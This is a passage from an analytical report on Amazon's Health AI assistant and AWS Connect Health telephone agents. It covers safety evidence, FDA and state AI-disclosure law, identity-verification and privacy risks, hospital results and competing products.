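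The findings in those cases were also current, whereas the records One Medical fetches may be out of date. Amazon should test whether Health AI's advice on the same emergency changes when it is also given an old, normal blood test. It should run the same check for suicidal thoughts, since ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when normal results were present.

One small trial provides some direct evidence that personal data makes a chatbot more useful. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, randomly assigned 45 dialysis patients in South Korea to a chatbot that had their clinical details, a similar one without them, or standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot had fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than those with the general one. The personalised group didn't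 do significantly better than patients with no chatbot, but only 14 people per group completed the trial, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The trial also didn't measure whether patients made safe decisions.

A personalised health assistant can still have safety problems. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a Nature study in which Google's personal health agent outperformed Gemini, its general model, on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

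The biggest problem the Oxford study found was that people couldn't tell which suggestion was right, and an on-call clinician could help with that. Someone who has read three possible explanations for her stomach pain could ask a One Medical clinician, who would ask what she had left out and wouldn't expect her to pick the diagnosis.

This works only if the patient reaches the clinician in time. Suppose Health AI made ChatGPT Health's mistake and told a man with a serious asthma attack to see a doctor within two days. If he started a video visit immediately, the clinician would probably hear him struggling to breathe and send him to hospital, but the clinician couldn't help if he booked an appointment for the next day or did nothing because the advice reassured him. AMIE's safety record is a poor guide to this risk because a doctor watched every AMIE conversation, whereas One Medical's clinicians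 see only some of Health AI's.

AI symptom tools can lead to better decisions. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues in which people were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using such a tool. So there is no reason to assume that Health AI makes its users worse off. Amazon could test this by repeating the Oxford experiment with Health AI, giving participants invented records and the option of calling a clinician. Apple at least began with research, launching its health chatbot in November as part of a study, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

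### When software is a medical device

US law does not require every health chatbot maker to run such a trial. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) power to demand evidence before a product goes on sale depends largely on whether the product is a medical device.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is, broadly, a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and it can consist entirely of software. Whether a product is a device depends heavily on the maker's intention, which the FDA judges from advertising and other evidence as well as from the label. A general chatbot may therefore become a device if its maker advertises it for diagnosing rashes, but not just because a user asks it about one.

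In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One is administrative software for clinics, including scheduling and billing, which should cover most of what Connect Health's telephone agents do. Another is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, such as a step counter.

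Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

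The third condition rules out tools for patients, and the reason is in the fourth. A doctor who reads "consider a statin" can look at the cholesterol result, remember the guideline and disagree. Dana, the Prime member with high cholesterol, can read the same advice but lacks the training to notice a mistake in it. The law therefore regulates software less strictly when its user can catch its mistakes. Connect Health's evidence mapping would help AWS meet the fourth condition.

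In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision software for clinicians and on wellness products. It said it generally wouldn't enforce the device rules against decision software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its earlier guidance had favoured software that offered a list of options. The new wellness guidance gave makers of wearables more freedom to report measurements such as blood pressure, provided they don't market the devices for diagnosing or managing disease.

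Neither change clearly covers Health AI, because its users are patients, and explaining an abnormal blood test or assessing a cough goes well beyond encouraging a healthy lifestyle.

An older FDA policy on mobile apps may give Amazon a better argument. It lists low-risk software that may be a medical device but for which the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The list includes apps that use a symptom checklist to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. Health AI does similar things. But the FDA had simple checklists in mind, and it is debatable whether an assistant that reads a patient's whole record and answers any question is low-risk.

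Amazon says Health AI isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment without a care provider, which suggests that it doesn't consider the assistant a regulated device. OpenAI uses almost the same words about ChatGPT Health (Healthcare Brew, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon means that Health AI isn't a device at all or that it is a device for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements. The difference matters because the FDA can change its enforcement policy much more easily than Congress can change the law. The disclaimer also wouldn't settle the question if the FDA decided that Amazon's other claims, such as that Health AI can explain what symptoms might mean, showed a different intended use.

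Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before it goes on the market, as many medical devices do. Such a requirement would have forced Amazon to show the FDA its error rates. But a company may change its models every few months, and a review of last spring's version is weak evidence about today's. The FDA already partly solves this problem for devices by approving a plan for future changes in advance, along with the tests the maker must run on each new version.

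### Telling patients that they are dealing with AI

Several states require disclosure of AI use. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice has to stay visible throughout. On the telephone, it has to be given at the beginning and end of the call. A message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed doesn't need a notice.

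AB 3030 doesn't cover ordinary scheduling calls, because it excludes administrative matters and names appointment scheduling as an example. A California hospital could let Connect Health book a patient's visit without giving the law's AI notice. But if the patient mentioned dizziness and the agent gave advice about it, the call would no longer be purely administrative, and the notice should already have come at the start. A hospital would therefore be safer announcing the AI on every call.

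It is less certain whether the law applies to Health AI. The law covers health care providers, which include One Medical's practices but not Amazon's shop. If the assistant is communicating on the practices' behalf, it must include the notice. Complying would require little change, since Amazon already presents the product as AI and offers a way to reach a clinician.

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 489, has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Calling an assistant "Dr. Amazon" would probably violate it. An older California law on bots covers online communication that deceives people in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it doesn't apply to a hospital's telephone line.

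Other states have different disclosure rules. Utah requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask, which could cover a scheduling call. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk exchanges, such as when AI collects health data and gives medical advice. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to disclose AI that they use in health care services or treatment, which probably doesn't include booking a visit.

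## June to November 2026: new tasks, outside doctors and rival products

For most of 2026, the only telephone agent that AWS sold as a finished product was the one that checks who is calling. On 17 November, at the HLTH USA conference, AWS made four more tasks generally available:

- Appointment management, which had been in preview, books, moves and cancels visits, including complex specialty appointments.
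- Prescription management takes requests for refills and renewals, and tells patients whether a refill is ready.
- Password reset sends a link for the patient portal, the website where patients see their test results and messages.
- Information assistance answers questions about matters such as parking and opening hours from material the hospital supplies.

### One call, several tasks

AWS calls the software that coordinates these tasks an orchestrator. It keeps track of the whole conversation, so callers can change the subject without starting again. In older phone systems, callers who finish one task often have to go back to the main menu to start another.

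Suppose Joan, the patient with high blood pressure, phones to arrange a follow-up visit. She gives her phone number, birth date and ZIP code, which match her record. The agent starts to offer her Tuesday, but she interrupts to say she can only do Thursdays, and it books a Thursday appointment.

Joan then says she is nearly out of amlodipine. The agent finds the prescription without asking who she is again, and asks whether she wants to pick up the tablets or have them delivered. The pharmacy can prepare a refill if she has any left; otherwise, a clinician has to approve a renewal.

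Finally, Joan asks where to park. The agent answers from the hospital's material. AWS says it asks a follow-up question first if the request is unclear, as it might be at a hospital with three garages. This part of the system can only answer questions and can't change her record. If Joan's phone had died before she finished, she could have called back and resumed the task, according to Pennic.

Verifying callers only once also gives them fewer chances to fail. The agent verified 92.3% of AWS's simulated patients. If failures were independent, a patient who had to be verified separately for two tasks would pass both checks about 85% of the time. But each added task can also fail, and AWS doesn't appear to have published success rates for the three new ones.

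### What the agents hand over

AWS says the agents don't give clinical advice. They always send a pharmacist any request for a controlled substance, such as an opioid, and any consultation about a medicine. Urgent calls go to staff.

The rule on controlled substances is the easiest to enforce, because software can check each drug against the government's published list. Clinical questions are harder to detect when they are part of an ordinary request. If Joan says, "I need more amlodipine, but it makes me dizzy when I stand up", she has asked for a refill and reported a possible side effect. An agent that dealt only with the refill would give her another month of a drug that might make her fall.

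The agent has to check for warning signs during every task, including those that seem to have nothing to do with medicine. A caller who asks about parking, for example, may want the nearest garage because he has been getting short of breath, which was on One Medical's list of red-flag symptoms in Tempe.

For specialty visits, the appointment agent follows what AWS calls the hospital's "triage rules". A heart clinic might want to see a patient with new palpitations within days but let a stable patient wait three months. The hospital writes the rule, but the agent has to decide which kind of patient the caller is from the caller's own description. It can make a serious mistake in that decision even if it gives no advice.

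### When one identity check opens several tasks

If a single identity check covers the whole call, it has to be strong enough for the riskiest task. An impostor who cancels Joan's appointment causes a nuisance, but one who gets into her portal can read her test results and her messages to her doctor.

A hospital may have chosen its three questions when the agent only verified callers before passing them to a clerk, who could still notice something odd. If it later turns on password resets and keeps those questions, it could easily overlook that the same answers now give a caller much more access.

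The reset link adds some protection if the agent emails or texts it only to contact details already on file, because an impostor then also needs access to Joan's phone or email. AWS doesn't appear to have said whether a caller can change those details during the call. The link also wouldn't stop an ex-husband who still shares her email account.

The prescription agent creates a less obvious privacy risk. When a patient calls, it reminds her about upcoming refills even if she called about something else. This is useful if she forgets her tablets, but a relative who passes the identity check to move her appointment could learn, without asking, that she takes an antidepressant. Anyone in the room could also hear this if she has the call on speaker.

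An accidental mix-up can also do more harm than before, because an agent that opens the wrong patient's record can now book a visit and request a drug in that person's name during the same call.

Banks ask for extra proof before a large transfer. A hospital could likewise require one more detail, or a code sent to the patient's phone, before a password reset. It is unclear whether AWS lets hospitals set a stricter check for one task than for another. A stricter check would also wrongly turn away more patients.

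### Connecting a hospital

At the March launch, hospitals got the telephone agents through Amazon Connect. They can now keep their existing phone systems and either forward calls to the agents or transfer them using SIP, a standard way of carrying calls over the internet. This makes a small trial easier, since a hospital could forward only one clinic's calls.

The agents also need access to the EHR. In July, AWS already had an app for Epic and offered links to Cerner and MEDITECH, two other EHRs. With the November version, information collected during a call to a hospital that uses Epic carries over when the agent transfers the patient to staff, Kayser reported. AWS also expanded its connection through Redox, a company that links health care software and has more than 12,000 EHR and clinical data sources in its network. AWS hasn't necessarily tested its booking agent with all of them, and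 a connection that can read a calendar may not be able to write to it.

AWS says on its product page that customers can start in "days instead of months" and also that they can start serving patients "within weeks". Creating an account and a test line may well take only days. It probably takes longer to write down which problems each doctor sees, how soon and for how long, since experienced schedulers often know these rules by heart. Someone also has to keep the information up to date, or the agent will give patients outdated details, such as directions to a parking garage that has closed.

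The price of verifying callers is low. In August, AWS's *Amazon Connect Health Pricing* listed a charge of $0.15 per conversation, whether or not the agent verified the caller. If each conversation saves a minute of staff time, as AWS reports for UC San Diego Health, the hospital pays $9 for every hour saved, well below what a call-centre worker in California earns. The $9 doesn't include setup costs, and the page had no prices for the other telephone tasks.

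### Temple Health

Temple Health, a hospital system in Philadelphia, is the second named hospital customer with results from real calls. According to Kayser, Joseph Alfonsi, who runs patient access there, said that Amazon's system had "handled patient verification on thousands of calls each week" since it went live in June. He said that patients were getting help faster as a result, and staff were spending less time on routine steps. Temple was looking forward to adding prescriptions, password resets and information assistance.

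Naji Shafi, AWS's director of healthcare AI, was more enthusiastic than Alfonsi. He called the technology "really transformative" and said Temple reached thousands of calls a week within a few weeks of starting. Alfonsi didn't give a figure for time saved.

The two accounts agree on the main facts, but they aren't independent, because Alfonsi's statement appeared in AWS's announcement, a blog post titled "One call, no waiting". Neither includes the number of callers who failed the check or Temple's total calls. Five months of steady use is still mildly encouraging, since a hospital getting many complaints would be unlikely to add more tasks.

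Temple, too, has experience only with verification. Alfonsi described the three new tasks as plans, and booking appointments wasn't among them. UC San Diego Health's 630 hours also came from verification. AWS therefore released four tasks for ordinary use without publishing any hospital's results on how well they work with real patients.

### Are 60% of calls routine?

AWS promoted the new tasks by claiming that up to 60% of patients' calls are routine. Shafi attributed the figure to customers, saying that health systems "tell us" so. AWS says on the product page that its telephone agents are designed to "address" up to 60% of incoming calls. Pennic reported that routine enquiries account for roughly 60% of calls.

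These versions mean different things. "Up to 60%" describes the hospitals with the most routine calls, while "roughly 60%" suggests a typical hospital. Agents can also address a call without completing it.

The number is plausible. If appointments alone make up half of all calls, as AWS estimated in 2025, refills, passwords and opening hours would need to add only 10 percentage points. AWS hasn't published the data behind either figure.

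But the agents won't complete all of those calls. AWS's tests with simulated patients imply that they complete 64% to 78% of bookings from start to finish. If they did equally well on other tasks, they would finish 38% to 47% of all calls at a hospital where 60% were routine. That would still be a large saving, but a hospital that cut its phone staff by 60% would be badly short of people.

A hospital that sorts calls by subject may also count some urgent calls as routine, such as the 2024 call about chest tightness that ended in a booking.

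### Health AI beyond One Medical

Health AI users gained access to many more doctors in September, when the online booking service Zocdoc launched its Care Access Network. The network lets patients book Zocdoc's doctors through other companies' products, including Health AI, Google's Gemini, the review site Yelp and the insurer Blue Shield of California. A doctor's office connects its calendar once, and its free slots appear in all of these products. Zocdoc exchanges data with more than 175 record and practice management systems, so bookings go straight into the office's schedule.

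Doctors join Zocdoc for free. According to Pennic, they pay a one-time fee when Zocdoc brings them a new patient, but nothing when an existing patient books or when someone searches for them by name. Zocdoc says its typical appointment takes place within 24 to 72 hours, compared with a national average of more than 30 days to see a specialist. The shorter wait helps patients, but it may reflect which doctors join, since those with open appointments have the most reason to pay for new patients.

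HIT Consultant (2026) reported in August that the network includes over 200,000 providers. Patients can't use it to book doctors who haven't joined.

One Medical also refers patients to hospital groups, about 20 of them according to the American Hospital Association's *Cleveland Clinic and Amazon One Medical Partner to Expand Primary Care*. These arrangements are older than the public version of Health AI and mostly depend on One Medical's clinicians:

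- In Chicago, One Medical patients can get referrals to specialists at Rush, whose own clinicians also staff some One Medical clinics, as the American Hospital Association's *Rush Partners with Amazon One Medical on Care Access* explains.
- In Manhattan, Montefiore became the main specialty partner in January 2026 and planned to offer coordinated care to patients of 15 One Medical offices.
- In the Cleveland area, One Medical and Cleveland Clinic opened their first joint primary care office in October 2025.

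The only published count of referrals dates from before Amazon opened Health AI to the public. Becker's ASC Review's *What’s new in Amazon’s healthcare strategy?* reported that the Chicago partner had received more than 20 referrals since the partnership began, all for in-person visits.

In March, HIT Consultant described Health AI as "seamlessly navigating patients" to Rush and Cleveland Clinic, but Amazon was still building that feature. A referral involves booking the visit, giving the specialist the patient's history and sometimes getting the insurer's approval.

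Amazon added other services during the year. Health Insights, a free feature of the One Medical app, analyses more than 50 measurements from ordinary blood tests and groups them under headings such as heart health and immune function (Becker's ASC Review, *What’s new with Amazon’s healthcare strategy?*). Another service offers treatment with GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. A consultation costs $39 by message or $59 by video, and Amazon Pharmacy can deliver the medicine the same day (Pennic, 2026, *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States*).

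Amazon doesn't appear to have published how many people use Health AI, how many booked through Zocdoc, or how many saw a hospital specialist as a result. The only usage figure is from April, when Amazon said virtual visits had nearly tripled.

### Does the assistant favour Amazon's own services?

Until September, the assistant could book only One Medical clinics, so it could hardly avoid favouring them. Now that it also offers Zocdoc's doctors, the order of the options matters more, because a user with a sore throat will probably take the first sensible one on the screen.

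Amazon doesn't appear to have directly explained how the assistant chooses between One Medical and other nearby doctors. It says that users can choose any pharmacy for a prescription renewal and that the assistant recommends products only on request. Amazon presents the link to One Medical's clinicians as its advantage over other chatbots, which is a good reason to offer them but doesn't explain how the assistant makes that choice.

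The best choice can depend on the user's insurance. Suppose Dana, the Prime member in Ohio, has used her five free consultations and develops a sinus infection. A message consultation with One Medical costs her $29, and Pay-per-visit doesn't take insurance. With a local doctor, she might pay only a $20 copay. One Medical is probably faster and the local doctor is cheaper, so an assistant that put Dana's interests first would tell her about both.

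Amazon has more to gain from prescribing weight-loss drugs than from treating a sinus infection. People often take GLP-1 drugs for months or years, so one conversation about weight could lead to repeated paid consultations and monthly sales at Amazon Pharmacy. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026) described this path from a question to a delivered prescription as Amazon's advantage over OpenAI. The path is convenient for patients who need the drug, but the One Medical clinician who must decide whether to prescribe it works for a practice whose parent company profits from the sale.

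Traditional health care has similar conflicts. Hospital groups often want their doctors to refer patients to the group's own specialists, and an independent doctor may own a share of the laboratory that runs their patients' tests. Software differs mainly in scale, because a small change to the order of options could redirect many thousands of patients at once without their noticing.

Nobody appears to have tested for this, though outsiders could do so fairly cheaply. They could give Health AI the same medical complaint from accounts in different cities and record which clinic and pharmacy it mentioned first, and whether it asked about insurance. They would need to repeat each question many times because the assistant's answers vary.

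### Rival assistants for patients

Several other companies offer patients something similar, but their products change quickly, so the table gives the date of the information on each.

| Product | Medical records | Power to act | Link to clinicians | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Health AI | One Medical fetches them, with the user's permission | Books visits and requests prescription renewals | One Medical, and outside doctors through Zocdoc | November 2026 |
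| OpenAI's ChatGPT Health | The user can connect records and wellness apps | Mainly answers questions | No clinic of its own | January 2026 |
| Microsoft's Copilot Health | Combines records, data from wearables and health history | Unclear | Unclear | March 2026 |
| Google's Gemini app | Not needed for booking | Books visits | Outside doctors through Zocdoc | August 2026 |

Amazon is the only one of the four that owns a national primary care company and a pharmacy. A rival would need years to build those, but it can add booking much sooner. Google added booking in August, a month before Zocdoc announced its wider network. Google users aged 18 and over can now compare open slots and book one without leaving the chat. In October, Zocdoc invited AI agents in general to book for patients. Its chief executive, Oliver Kharraz, called this a "contrarian move" when much of the industry is wary of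 such agents (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*).

OpenAI and Google don't have clinics, so they don't earn a consultation fee when their assistants tell somebody to see a doctor. That is an advantage for users, but they have to explain everything again to a doctor who hasn't seen the conversation. Health AI can pass a summary to a One Medical clinician, but it is unclear whether it can do the same for a doctor booked through Zocdoc. If it can't, Amazon's main safeguard is weaker for those visits.

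Apple is moving more slowly, and in November it began a study of a health chatbot with OpenEvidence, which makes AI for clinicians. The companies will examine what makes consumers trust such a tool and how good its answers are, and Apple could use the findings in later products, according to Parduhn (2026), in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*.

### Rival products for hospitals and insurers

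Connect Health's competitors differ more from one another, especially in what they can change.

| Product | Users | Medical records | Power to act | Link to clinicians | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Connect Health | Hospitals, clinics and software makers | Reads the EHR during calls; software makers supply records for its other tools | Books visits, requests refills and sends password links | Transfers callers to the hospital's staff; clinicians review notes | November 2026 |
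| Google's Gemini for Healthcare | Hospitals and insurers | Combines records from Epic and other systems | Prepares paperwork but can't change records | Clinicians check its findings and make decisions | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agents | Insurers and software makers, in tests | Whatever the software they operate displays | Operate EHRs and insurers' websites | Help with referrals | November 2026 |
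| Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare | Providers and insurers | Depends on what the customer connects | Depends on what the customer connects | Supports the customer's staff | March 2026 |
| Epic's own assistants | Patients, clinicians and billing staff | Built into the EHR | Scheduling, notes and billing | The patient's own hospital | Announced August 2025 |

Google Cloud launched Gemini for Healthcare on 10 November, a week before AWS's expansion. It can merge a patient's scattered records into one summary, flag conflicts between them, and estimate what the patient will owe. *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026) reported that it cites a source for each finding, much like AWS's evidence mapping, and can't edit records for now. This limit makes it safer in one respect, because a doctor can catch a wrong summary before it does harm, whereas Connect Health's booking agent can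 cancel the wrong visit before anyone checks.

OpenAI is testing a more flexible approach, computer-use agents, with the insurer Cigna, CVS Health, and two makers of AI scribes, Abridge and Ambience, according to Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*. A computer-use agent operates software through its screens, clicking buttons and filling in forms, so it can work with an old insurance website that other software can't connect to. But it may also be able to click anything an employee with the same login could, and a redesigned page might cause it to make mistakes. AWS's telephone agents use a small set of approved tools, which limits both the tasks they can do and the damage they can cause.

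Google and OpenAI are both working on prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before they will pay for some treatments. AWS doesn't list it among Connect Health's functions. This is a large gap. According to American Medical Association figures quoted by Gioino, each physician completes about 40 of these requests a week, which take the physician and staff around 13 hours. Northwell Health, one of Google's first customers, has about 400 employees whose only job is to contest insurers' refusals.

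Epic may be the most awkward competitor for AWS. In August 2025 it announced three assistants: Emmie for patients, Art for clinicians and Penny for billing. They cover much of the same work as Connect Health and are part of software that many hospitals already use. AWS also needs a connection to Epic to look up a patient or book a visit at those hospitals. AWS would have to convince them that its agents are enough of an improvement to justify a second supplier, and it has published no comparison that would help them decide.
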